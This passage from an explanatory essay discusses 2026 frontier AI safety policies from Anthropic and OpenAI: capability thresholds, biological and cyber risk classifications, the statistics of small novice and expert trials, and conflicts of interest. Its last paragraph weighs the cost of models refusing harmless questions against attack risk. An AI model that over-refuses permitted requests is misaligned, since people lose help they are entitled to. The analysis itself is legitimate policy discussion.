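Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), recommends that any leading developer make a "strong argument" that its model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The burden of proof stays with the developer, but Anthropic no longer promises to meet the standard regardless of what its competitors do. It argues that the world could become less safe if careful companies stop while others continue. In terms of the formula, a safeguard at one company prevents less harm if attackers can switch to another company's model, so acting alone is harder to justify.

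Anthropic commits to keeping or improving its existing protections against known biological weapons, and to reporting every three to six months on whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic would therefore not loosen its safeguards after an inconclusive trial, but it wouldn't automatically add new ones either.

The policy doesn't specify how common an effect must be to count. If AI made success ten times as likely for one person in fifty and did nothing for anyone else, the average chance of success would rise by 18%. Careful readers could disagree about whether that makes people "significantly more likely" to succeed.

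In July 2025, OpenAI also said in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat the system as High in biological and chemical capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), High is the level below Critical, the most dangerous. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that before release, a High model must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, and that a Critical model also needs them during development.

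OpenAI errs on the side of caution by counting refusals as correct answers when it estimates what a model could do without its safety training. Infobae reports that this raised GPT-Rosalind-6's score on the biological risk test to 85.0%, above the 80% that OpenAI takes as a sign of High capability. The score is an upper estimate, since the model would presumably have got some of the refused questions wrong.

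A case from cybersecurity shows how a precaution can lead to better evidence. OpenAI first said that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. After more tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that it now believed the model had reached that level. Doubts about biology will usually last longer, because researchers can repeat hacking tests many times on computers, while a laboratory trial of novices takes months.

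By November 2026, OpenAI had determined that both GPT-6.2 models met its High threshold for biological capability, and the uncertainty was now about whether they met the Critical one. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate tests for the two levels. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that the models deserve the Critical label but is "not so confident that they don't". Another inconclusive trial of novices would probably not change their High classification. OpenAI's rules may also change, since Constantin reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

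Small samples also affect decisions not to act. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that Anthropic's decision to place that model below the novel-weapons threshold depends mostly on evaluations by people, which may have involved fewer than ten experts. If ten experts tried something and none succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. That is a weak basis for ruling out a rare effect, even if the experts' detailed criticisms of the model are sound.

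A company loses customers when it refuses harmless questions, but the public would suffer most of the damage from an attack. If L is 100 times C for society and the company expects to bear a tenth of L, its threshold for acting is about 9% instead of 1%. Walsh warned in 2024 that people would perceive a conflict of interest if AI companies funded the studies used to judge their models. The same concern applies when those companies decide what to do about an inconclusive result.
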